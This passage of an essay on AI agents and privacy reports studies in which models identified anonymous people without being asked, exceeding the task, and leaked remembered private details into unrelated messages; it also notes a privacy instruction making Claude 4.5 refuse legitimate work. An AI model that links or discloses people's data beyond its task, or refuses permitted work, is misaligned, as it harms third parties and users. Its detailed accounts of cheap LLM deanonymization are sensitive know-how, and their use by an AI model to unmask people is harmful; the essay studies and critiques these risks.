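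Errors can also build up when one inference rests on another, a practice Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. One study used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was walking, then used the walk to infer the owner's emotions. If each step is right 80% of the time and a mistake at either step makes the result wrong, the result is right only 64% of the time.

High accuracy scores only show that a model's inferences match the labels its developers chose. The developers also choose the cut-off for applying a label. If the model assigns a person an 80% probability of having some trait, that person gets the label at a cut-off of 79% but not at 81%.

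*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) reports a small test that supports the objection. A model estimated the personality scores of 46 people from their online behaviour. When it inferred the scores directly, their average correlation with the people's own questionnaire answers was about zero. A more elaborate method that considered several interpretations raised the correlation only to 0.10.

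The objection is much weaker when the question has a definite answer. Someone either wrote a review or didn't, and Claude Fable 5.2 often identifies the author correctly. So an agent should be more suspicious of its conclusions about emotions, personality or sexual orientation than of those about where someone lives. Daniel's case falls in between, because doctors can diagnose dementia, but grief, alcohol, a new medicine or depression could also explain the change in his messages.

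### False inferences and the use of confidence

A false inference can do as much harm as a true one. If an agent shares a wrong guess about Daniel with his friends and they stop trusting his judgement, he can't correct them because he won't know why they stopped. He also gets none of the benefits that might have justified telling them.

In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, users disliked false inferences more often than true ones. Of the 215 inferences, they were uncomfortable with 22 of the 34 they rated inaccurate and 15 of the 166 they rated accurate. One participant objected that the model had inferred a habit from a single request.

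The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested correctly identified only half of the women, and it often treated an interest in technical subjects as a sign of being male. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain, and it identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its guesses revealed private details about people who fit its stereotypes and attributed false ones to people who didn't.

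A further problem is that when a condition is rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Hendriks and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Neurology* in 2021 that about 119 in every 100,000 people aged 30 to 64 have dementia. Suppose an agent could detect 90% of them from their messages and wrongly flagged only 5% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, it would flag about 107 who had dementia and 4,994 who didn't, or roughly 47 false alarms for every correct warning. An agent that knew only its detection rate would therefore be far too confident in its inference about Daniel.

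A model's stated confidence gives some indication of whether it is right. Desai and colleagues found that when Claude Fable 5.2 put its confidence in an author's name at 25% or more, it was correct 87% of the time. But they could check every answer against a known author. Nobody has comparable evidence for an agent's suspicions about the health of its user's friends, so its stated confidence in those suspicions deserves less trust.

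How confident an agent needs to be in an inference should depend on what it will do with it. A weak suspicion is enough reason to choose a quiet restaurant, because everyone can still enjoy the meal if the suspicion is wrong. Telling a friend that Daniel may be ill would require far stronger evidence. If the agent has good reason to raise the matter, it should describe what it saw, such as Daniel asking for the date three times in a week, and leave out the diagnosis so that the listener can weigh other explanations.

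Even high confidence that an inference is true doesn't give an agent permission to share it, so the agent has to decide separately who should hear it. The 15 accurate but unwelcome conclusions in the study by Monteiro and colleagues included one about legal records connected with a participant's gender identity. Greater certainty would not have made that conclusion more welcome to the participant.

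### How the law treats inferred data

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protected the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. A company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether its methods are reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

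The EU has not adopted this right, but its Court of Justice has since extended some protection to information that can be inferred. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data about health or sexual orientation, unless an exception like explicit consent applies. In August 2022, the Court ruled on a Lithuanian law that required certain officials to declare their private interests for publication online (Case C-184/20). The declarations included the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The Court therefore held that publishing the names counted as processing sensitive data.

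Two later judgments extended this reasoning. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so it covers false inferences too. In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer. Zaman and Garimella overlook this case law when they write that regimes like the GDPR offer virtually no protection against inferred data.

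Such a broad reading is a problem because a good enough model might infer something sensitive from almost any text. A draft of the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law, would have limited the special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. The draft leaked in November 2025, and the Commission left that change out of the proposal it published later that month.

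The EU's AI Act regulates some inferences when a system draws them. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. It has also banned systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. As the Commission interprets them, both bans concern biometric data such as faces and voices, so they don't cover an agent that infers the same things from text messages.

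California's privacy law counts inferences about consumers as personal information. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask a business to disclose the inferences it holds about them, including those it drew from public records.

These laws mostly bind organisations. The GDPR exempts individuals engaged in purely personal activities, so it would not stop the woman planning the reunion from hearing her agent's suspicion about Daniel. The company that runs the agent is not exempt. Daniel could ask the company what it had inferred about him, but he would first have to find out that his friend was using an agent.

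## Combining scattered facts about a person

The agent that read Daniel's messages had them all in one place. More often, facts about a person are scattered across records that different people keep for different reasons, and combining those records can reveal something that no single record contains.

A well-known demonstration involved William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. In the mid-1990s a state agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees after removing the names. Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll for Weld's home city for $20. Neither source alone linked Weld's name to his diagnoses, but both included ZIP codes (American postcodes), birth dates and sex. Only one man in Weld's ZIP code had his date of birth, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital records.

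### How a few facts single out one person

The match worked because few people share even three ordinary attributes. For example, a woman might live in a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, half of them female, with ages spread evenly over 80 years.

| What someone knows about her | Other residents who also fit |
|---|---|
| ZIP code | 9,999 |
| ZIP code and sex | 4,999 |
| ZIP code, sex and year of birth | About 62 |
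| ZIP code, sex and full date of birth | About 0.17 |

The last figure is an average, and it means that about five women in six would be the only woman in their ZIP code with their birth date. Real populations are less evenly distributed. Sweeney estimated that these attributes single out 87% of Americans, while Philippe Golle's recalculation in 2006 gave 63%. Attributes that usually go together narrow the field less. If an agent already knows that someone is a nurse, learning that she works in a hospital adds little.

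Naming a person who is unique in a dataset still requires finding another record that contains both the same attributes and a name, and that search used to be the hard part.

Combining facts can also reveal a pattern in the life of someone whose name is already known. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a volunteer who had posted about cafés near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. From these posts, an agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, where their family home was and roughly how wealthy they were. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post had disclosed any of it.

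### Practical obscurity and the mosaic theory

American law uses the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when facts about them are hard to find. The term comes from *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), which began when a CBS journalist and a press freedom group asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico. His family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a congressman. The FBI kept "rap sheets", which summarised a person's arrests, charges and convictions across the country. Much of this information was already public in some courthouse or police station, so the journalists argued that Medico had little privacy left to protect.

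The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was "a vast difference" between records someone might find by searching courthouses around the country and a computerised summary in one place. He held that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records.

The ruling only interpreted an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies release, so a journalist with enough time could still have visited every courthouse and published what they found.

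The mosaic theory is that a collection of facts can reveal more than the same facts do separately. The US government used it from the 1970s to justify withholding harmless-looking documents that a foreign spy might fit together. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court applied the idea to police who had tracked a suspect's car for four weeks. Any passer-by could have seen one trip, but no stranger would have seen them all, and together they revealed his habits.

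An agent that finds a neighbour's thirty-year-old conviction in a county archive removes the conviction's practical obscurity, the protection it had from being hard to find, without combining any facts. Building a mosaic means combining facts about a person, and those facts may all have been easy to find, such as a year of posts on a popular public account.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in 2012 that courts would struggle to apply the mosaic theory, because it doesn't settle how many pieces make a mosaic or which pieces to count together. An agent would have the same trouble with a rule to stop after a certain number of facts. It would do better to consider what the facts reveal together. Two facts are too many if they are a woman's new address and the hours when she is alone there, while a hundred facts about a company director's business interests may do the director no harm.

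### Whether public facts stay public when someone joins them

Suppose a man asks his agent about Ruth, who has just moved in next door. A planning application gives her address, a hospital newsletter thanks her for running the Thursday night shift, and a school newsletter mentions that she is raising her son alone. Together, these facts suggest that the boy is by himself on Thursday nights.

Some people would say that Ruth has no grounds for complaint. Anyone may read both the hospital newsletter and the school's. If reading either one doesn't wrong her, it is hard to see how reading both could. It would be strange to let people read a public record only if they had read no others. Historians, biographers and voters combine public facts all the time.

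Nissenbaum's reply about inference covers part of this case, because the hours when the boy is alone are a new type of information. But it doesn't explain why people object to strangers having a rap sheet, which only lists facts that already exist elsewhere.

The rap sheet reduced the effort of finding the facts, and that effort used to discourage people from looking. When it took days to assemble a dossier on a neighbour, few people did it without a serious reason, such as a lawsuit. They also had to ask clerks and librarians, who might wonder why they wanted to know. Society needed no rule against compiling dossiers out of idle curiosity because the effort prevented most of them. The lack of a rule therefore shows only that the question seldom came up, not that people approved.

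The effort of combining facts was a crude substitute for a norm. A rich or obsessive person could always overcome it, and it hindered a worker investigating a crooked employer as much as it hindered a stalker. An obstacle isn't worth defending just because it once protected somebody. But people relied on these obstacles when they decided what to publish. The hospital thanked Ruth by name because it expected her colleagues to read the newsletter, and it had no reason to consider what the school might print.

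A survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that people have no settled rule about combining scattered facts about a person. The researchers asked 60 people about a stranger using AI to investigate someone. On average, participants rated combining facts from several sources as more invasive than inferring a fact from one source or looking up a fact that someone had stated openly. But their answers on whether investigating public information invaded privacy at all ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

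### What agents can link, and at what cost

Agents have removed most of the effort of combining scattered facts about a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers from a description of each user, then asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

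They also tested whether their system could start from a person's LinkedIn profile and find that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It succeeded in 45% of cases, at a setting strict enough that 99% of its matches were right. An older statistical technique succeeded in 0.1%.

Matching was much harder when the only material was people's discussion of films in different Reddit communities, but it became easier the more they had written. When the system was set so that 90% of its matches were right, it linked 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

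These success rates probably overstate the danger to careful people. The Hacker News users had made their identities public, and someone trying to hide would reveal less. Lermen and colleagues chose them because they thought it unethical to unmask forum users who wanted to stay anonymous. They expect the false-match rate to carry over to such users better than the success rate, since an attacker can decline to guess when the evidence is weak.

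Other tests involved people with more reason to expect anonymity. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, including 125 scientists, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used an LLM to examine the 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned published work, and matched six to the specific publication. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost under $0.50. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, so those matches identified the interviewee. The model also matched a seventh interview with high confidence, but Li rejected that match after checking it by hand.

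Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified nine correctly and two wrongly. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully verify either set of matches.

Some participants had criticised their colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills. Anthropic told Li that the participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But agreeing to publish an interview without a name doesn't mean agreeing to let anyone add the name. The advice could also work only if scientists could tell which details of their work would lead an agent to them.

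Chen and colleagues instead started with a name and an employer or university, and had an agent compile profiles of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes for under $3, and 93% of them were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes per person and found about 15 facts, all correct. The agent's average profile therefore contained about seven false statements, which a reader couldn't easily have identified.

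Researchers are easy subjects because they publish a lot about themselves. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, the agent still found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of these as accurate. Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that somebody had published without their consent.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisits two famous data releases. In 2006, AOL published millions of its users' searches with numbers in place of names. The researchers chose 40 search histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and for ten of them an agent found a name that the researchers could corroborate. Netflix had released film ratings without names. Given two slightly inaccurate ratings by one person, GPT-5 found that person's record among 1,000 in 79% of cases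 and Claude 4.5 did so in 53%, compared with 56% for the older statistical technique.

Newer models outperform all of those in these studies, so current agents can probably do more. But in every test described so far, a person had set out to identify or profile somebody, so the results show what an agent could do for a stalker or a suspicious employer. They are poor evidence of how an agent behaves when its user has no such aim.

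### When nobody asked the agent to identify anyone

Ko and colleagues also tested agents on harmless tasks. They made up pairs of datasets with ten people in each. One dataset identified its people and the other was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. In some runs, the user asked an ordinary business question that required both datasets, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In others, the user openly asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent picked out the right person.

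| Model | Harmless question | Open request to find a match | Harmless question, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude 4.5 identified the person almost as often without being asked as when asked. GPT-5 rarely did so without being asked, although it was clearly able to.

The 77% doesn't show how often this happens in everyday use, because the tables were tiny, a match always existed, and Ko and colleagues designed the conversations to elicit one. A human analyst would also have had to line up the two tables to answer the question, but would normally report the overall pattern without identifying an anonymous reviewer as a particular customer.

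The agent itself produces that extra sentence, and could easily do so during a personal errand. Suppose the agent planning the reunion reads hotel reviews and recognises an anonymous reviewer as one of the guests. Her review mentions that she is about to leave her husband. The booking doesn't depend on who wrote the review, so the agent should neither mention the match nor save it.

The privacy instruction modestly reduced task completion on the harmless questions, from 97% to 92% for Claude 4.5 and from 87% to 77% for GPT-5. When the user named a person to find, however, Claude 4.5's completion rate dropped from 99% to 45% because it also refused legitimate work.

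Chen and colleagues tested an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks on their own profiling system, and it almost never worked. So an instruction may stop an agent from linking people by accident, but it gives little protection against a user determined to link them.

### Glasses that recognise faces

People wearing camera glasses can do this kind of linking on the street. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's Ray-Ban glasses with a face search engine and public databases. Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*, reports that the students identified strangers and retrieved their workplaces, relatives and home addresses. They confirmed the details with several of these strangers by chatting to them, and the strangers had no idea how the students knew.

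Train passengers show their faces to everyone in the carriage without thinking of this as giving out their addresses. A face reveals little to strangers who can't connect it to other records.

Meta was also working on a system like the one the students had assembled themselves. In June 2026, *WIRED* reported that the app for Meta's glasses contained code for an unreleased face-recognition feature called NameTag. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, noted that the feature did not appear to be switched on and that Meta said it was still only exploring the technology.

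Meta removed the code within days. By then it was on 50 million phones, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). In *VICTORY*, a statement from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited the public outcry for the removal.

In September, *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* (Hawkins, 2026) described face recognition as still only a possibility for Meta's next glasses. Norway was by then considering restrictions on camera glasses or a ban. In October, *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) reported that regulators were moving from warnings to restrictions. Later that month, two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, asked Meta how it had evaluated the privacy risks of its glasses, according to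 *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026).

Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues that governments should use existing laws against misuse and that the US should pass a general privacy law, instead of restricting smart glasses specifically. Existing laws would cover a wearer who harasses someone, but they mostly take effect after the wearer has found the person, who may never learn how the wearer found them.

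Identifying strangers by their faces may not fall into a norm gap, because there is already a norm for learning a stranger's name. You ask, and the stranger may decline. Glasses that name everyone in view take away that choice. But if a blind wearer's friends have agreed to let the glasses recognise them, she learns only what a sighted person would see when one of them comes in.

### Journalists, banks and lost relatives

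Refusing to combine facts about people would prevent a lot of valuable work. The reporters in the 1989 case wanted to know whether a defence contractor had bought a congressman's help. Such investigations often depend on combining information from company registers, property records and court files. Journalists also have norms for this work. They look for a public interest in the story, check their facts and give the people they accuse a chance to reply.

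An agent can help a journalist within those norms. It usually can't verify that its user is a journalist, but it can consider what the user is trying to find out. Anyone can reasonably ask who owns a company that won a public contract, but a request to find out which school the owner's daughter attends would need a special justification.

Banks compare applications and accounts to detect people using false identities. The law requires banks to check who their customers are, and customers generally expect it, so a norm already covers this use of their information. The main danger is a wrong match. About one in ten of the names the agent gave in the Hacker News study was wrong. If a bank froze accounts based on matches with that error rate, it would freeze one innocent customer's account for every nine it froze correctly. A match should therefore lead to a further check by someone who can look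 at the evidence and hear from the customer.

Searches for lost relatives are harder to judge because the person being sought may not want to be found. An adopted woman has a strong interest in knowing who her birth mother is, and an agent might find the mother in an afternoon by combining old public records. But the mother may never have told her present family about the birth. It is also possible that a man who says he is looking for his sister is actually looking for a partner who fled from him.

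Some adoption reunion services contact the relative privately and ask whether they want to be in touch. An agent could pass what it finds to such a service without giving the user a name or an address. The mother would then keep some of the choice that obscurity used to give her, and the daughter would have a better chance of an answer. The service would still have to make contact carefully, since someone else in the house could open a letter and learn the secret.

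## Remembering across conversations

An agent can also draw on what its own user told it months ago. A language model can't do this by itself, because it begins every conversation in the same trained state. Other software has to store text from earlier conversations and insert it into later ones. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of memory from memorisation, in which a model reproduces passages from its training data. Users can view and delete stored memories, but nobody can easily find or delete a single fact in a model's parameters.

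### How an agent's memory works

ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024 as a list of short notes that the model wrote during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a newer method, in which a background process reads many past chats, writes a summary of the user and revises it over time. For example, if the summary says the user is planning a trip to Singapore in July, the process later updates it to say that they went.

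Anthropic's assistant, Claude, keeps short files on different topics and updates them as the user chats. Cowork, an agent that prepares documents such as budgets, uses the same memory, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. In both products, users can ask the assistant to remember something, but it also saves details without being asked.

Software commonly brings memories back either by putting everything it has stored in front of each new conversation or by searching for items that resemble the current request and inserting only those. Either way, the model usually receives a flat list and has to work out which items suit the occasion, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). Searching by subject doesn't settle this, because a note about chemotherapy is relevant to a request for time off work,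 but the user may not want her employer to know about it.

Deleting a memory can be difficult because the same fact may be stored in several places. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes what each control does not delete.

| What the user does | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | A separate saved memory that came from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | The original chat, and a log for up to 30 days |
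| Selects "Don't mention this again" | The chat, file or email that contains the information |
| Turns memory off | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Disconnects an app | Past conversations that used the app's content |

Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details. They can also start a temporary chat, which creates no memories, or limit memory to a single project. Such limits aren't always as strict as they look. Anthropic once said that giving each project its own memory would keep sensitive conversations contained. One version of its help page still describes project memories as separate, but according to another, Claude can refer to a project's memory outside that project unless the user changes a setting.

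### What memory is good for

Memory makes an assistant much more useful. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out what was compatible. With memory, it named a part that fitted the user's camera and housing. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's recall of facts about users rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to their preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

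Memory is more useful to someone with a long illness or a disability, who would otherwise have to explain it again in every conversation. Memory can also protect people's feelings. One of OpenAI's sample preferences is "don't bring up Stan again", which an assistant can follow only if it remembers Stan.

### Forgetting and separate listeners

The norm against repeating a friend's confidences doesn't limit how long you may remember them. It never had to, because friends forget most of what they hear. In *Delete* (2009), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that forgetting used to be the default and remembering took effort, and that digital storage has reversed this. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. In 2006 a US border guard searched for Feldmar's name, found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and turned him away.

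Lawmakers have sometimes limited how long institutions can use personal information, because records don't fade by themselves. American credit reports have to drop bankruptcies after ten years. Since 2016, France has let many people who recovered from cancer withhold that history from insurers once enough time has passed. Friends didn't need a similar rule because their memories fade. People tacitly relied on that when they told each other things, and an assistant's memory removes this protection without breaking any rule that people would recognise.

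People also rely on keeping their listeners separate, which the sociologist Erving Goffman called audience segregation. A woman might tell her doctor how much she drinks, a friend that her marriage is failing, and a colleague that she wants to leave her job. No norm forbids the colleague to mention her drinking in a reference, because the colleague doesn't know about it. If she tells one assistant all three things, that separation is gone. Abhisek Dash, who studies ChatGPT's memory, told Gizmodo that "there is no boundary anymore" because the system acts as adviser, friend, doctor and lawyer (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes*, 2026).

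Spouses, family solicitors and private secretaries have always heard and remembered a lot about several parts of a person's life, and we expect great discretion from them. They are good models for an agent. But professions often avoid overlap between roles instead of managing it. For example, medical codes discourage doctors from treating their own families, and therapists are not supposed to befriend their clients. An assistant that refused to help the same person with both work and illness would lose much of its value, so it has to find another way to keep information from each setting separate.

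There is often an obvious norm about whether an agent may pass a memory to somebody else, but it is less clear when the agent should bring the memory up with the user. Suppose a woman talks to her assistant throughout a winter of depression. A year later she asks it to help plan a large project at work, and it reminds her how badly she coped last winter. Her colleagues couldn't have said this, and a friend might have forgotten or would have chosen a better moment. She may be grateful, or she may feel that she can never get away from that winter, and no entrenched norm settles whether the assistant should have mentioned it. Quietly planning her a lighter schedule might seem kinder, but she couldn't object to an assumption she didn't know about. It would resemble Target hiding its baby coupons among the lawn mowers.

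### What ChatGPT saved about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined real ChatGPT memories. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their own data under the GDPR and donated it to the study. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without an explicit request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed some that users phrased differently, but probably too few to change the conclusion that users hadn't asked for most entries. The newer background method depends even less on requests.

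About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, but this category was broad. Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal, and 14% recorded an emotion. One example was a note that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

Personal data as the GDPR defines it appeared in 28% of entries, and 7% of entries contained data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one entry with specially protected data. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive information without being asked. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data.

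Most memory entries stayed close to what users had written, though GPT-4o rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a bad inference saved to memory can affect every later conversation.

### Memories in the wrong task

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how models use personal details stored in memory. It used ten fictional people, each with about 147 details on matters such as health, money and legal trouble. For each person, a model wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease, with all of that person's details available to it as memories.

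The same detail could be necessary in one task and inappropriate in another. GPT-5 labelled each pairing of detail and task while role-playing people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the pairings on which all three agreed. The models then wrote five versions of every message.

| Model | Private details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
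| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Some of the leaks were serious. One message told a landlord that the user's nursing licence was suspended, and another gave an employer's benefits office a divorce case number.

In the middle column, a detail counts as leaked if it appeared even once in any task where it didn't belong. After one task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the details. After 40 tasks it had leaked 9.6%, and with five attempts at each task, 25.1%. This doesn't mean that a quarter of its messages contained a leak. Similarly, if a detail has a 1% chance of appearing in any one message, the chance that it appears at least once in 40 messages is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%. An agent that writes dozens of messages a week therefore needs a very low error rate per message.

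The models often identified the right general subject but got the details wrong. For example, GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial information it needed, but added financial details it didn't need. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced the leaks but also made it leave out necessary information. Letting a model reason before it answered worked better, with little loss of necessary information.

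The test probably made leaks more likely than in ordinary use, because its instructions told the models that the memories "should be considered" when constructing a response. The models are also more than a year old. Most of the newer assistants that Huang and colleagues tested seldom named a sensitive fact outright when warned against oversharing, so open leaks may now be less common. But individual products could still get worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for helpfulness can make a model volunteer remembered details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

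### Harm that appears only when sessions combine

In *CIMemories*, each private detail was already in memory as a complete statement. KC and colleagues are concerned with harm that nobody can find by looking at one step. They call a privacy harm compositional if it meets three conditions:

1. Every step is lawful by itself.
2. Every step is necessary, so that removing any one would have prevented the harm.
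3. The chain as a whole moves information out of the setting where the person shared it, against that setting's norms or a law protecting the information, and this has a real effect on the person.

Their example is X, a cancer survivor who under national law does not have to tell insurers about the past diagnosis. X has switched on a chatbot's memory and talks to the chatbot about the fear that the cancer will return. Later X asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits the form, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher risk.

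The argument is legal, without experiments, and its first condition is open to dispute. European law already forbids companies to use personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for, so the chatbot's draft might be unlawful by itself. KC and colleagues reply that the company's declared purpose was "personalised assistance", which covers the draft. X also had a chance to read the form before sending it, but may not have realised what an underwriter could deduce from a career break.

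The law already protects X's silence, so this isn't a case where no norm applies. An agent could still miss the violation if it checked only whether each sentence on the form was true and harmless. The insurer didn't know what X had said in the earlier conversation, and X wasn't thinking about it. The chatbot had access to both that conversation and the questionnaire, so it was in the best position to prevent the harm.

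*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar problem using 288 fictional cases in which no single session reveals the secret but the whole history does. In one case, several sessions together show that the user is repaying overdue rent through a scheme at a neighbourhood centre. The user later asks for a short message to a letting office about changing a payment date. The message doesn't need to mention the scheme.

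The researchers tested six memory systems with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers connected the user with the sensitive service, its location and the date. The six systems disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 22.9% when the model had the full history and zero when it had none. But without any history, the model declined all or part of the request in 53% of its answers, compared with 4% with the full history.

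Disclosures depended as much on the links between records as on the facts in them. When Yang and colleagues replaced the shared names and labels linking the records, disclosures by a system called MemGPT dropped from 15% to under 2%, although the service, place and date were still visible. A filter that checks each new memory for sensitive words would therefore miss the problem, because the system can't predict what later sessions will add to a saved date or booking code.

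A stronger privacy instruction roughly halved disclosures for MemGPT but barely changed them for another system, A-Mem. Adding a second model to check each answer before release almost eliminated disclosures for both. But the checking model was told what each task permitted, which a real agent would have to work out for itself. The results also come from invented cases and models much weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model might disclose less, but it would also be better at making the connection.

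### People the user mentioned

Users can inspect much of what an assistant remembers about them, but the people they mention have no such access. If the brother whose sister wrote to him about her divorce asks his assistant how to support her, it may save that her husband had an affair and that she isn't sleeping. He can read, correct or delete these notes, but his sister probably doesn't know they exist.

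He does nothing wrong by asking. People have always talked to friends and therapists about their relatives, and they couldn't get much help otherwise. An assistant also needs some facts about other people to be useful, such as which dinner guest is allergic to nuts. But a friend would hear the sister's news once and half forget it, while the assistant's notes may last for years and contain only her brother's side of the story. If she and her husband reconcile, the assistant will keep treating them as separated until her brother mentions the change.

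Nobody seems to have measured how much of this information assistants hold. Dash and colleagues found that names were the most common kind of personal data in the entries they studied, but they didn't separate users' own names from other people's. The controls are also one-sided. In OpenAI's example, the user can stop ChatGPT from mentioning Stan, though OpenAI says this doesn't delete the underlying source. Stan has no say in whether ChatGPT mentions him or whether the source is deleted.

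Giving third parties the same controls would intrude on users' privacy. Assistants organise memories by user, so to show the sister everything it held about her, a company would have to search other people's private conversations for her name and then reveal what her brother had said in confidence. It is better to save less about her. For most purposes, the assistant only needs to remember that the brother is supporting a relative through a difficult time, and it can leave out the affair.

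### What switching memory on authorises

A company could answer many of these complaints by pointing out that the user turned memory on, or at least left it on. Memory is meant to carry information from one conversation to another, and users who don't want that can switch it off.

This is a good answer when the information comes back to the user, but a poor one when it goes to somebody else. Someone who has told an assistant about a heart condition and then asks for a hiking route should expect a gentle one. But under contextual integrity, a landlord is a new recipient, and the user's choice in a settings menu didn't cover landlords. KC and colleagues also argue that a person who shares medical facts to get health advice hasn't agreed to have them in an email to a colleague, even if that person opted into memory. Similarly, a husband who writes letters for his sick wife may know everything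 about her illness but still leaves it out of a letter to the landlord.

It can be easy to overlook when remembered information reaches a new recipient. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, to word a web search. A remembered diagnosis could make a search more useful in the same way, but whoever runs the search engine would also receive it.

A specific request to remember something authorises more than the general memory setting does. A user who says "remember that I'm allergic to penicillin" would surely want her agent to tell a hospital. If she mentions a miscarriage while asking why she can't sleep, the agent has much less reason to think she wants it passed on, even to a doctor treating her for something unrelated. She cannot waive the terms on which other people confided in her, whether through a setting or a request.

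To respect these differences, an agent has to remember how it learned something as well as what it learned. KC and colleagues propose that systems record the setting in which the user provided each piece of information, and check any new use against that record. A note that X had cancer would then include the fact that X disclosed it while looking for support. The agent could use the note the next time X was frightened, and leave both the cancer and the career break out of the insurance form, as long as the form's questions and the law allowed X to omit them.

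## Withholding by default

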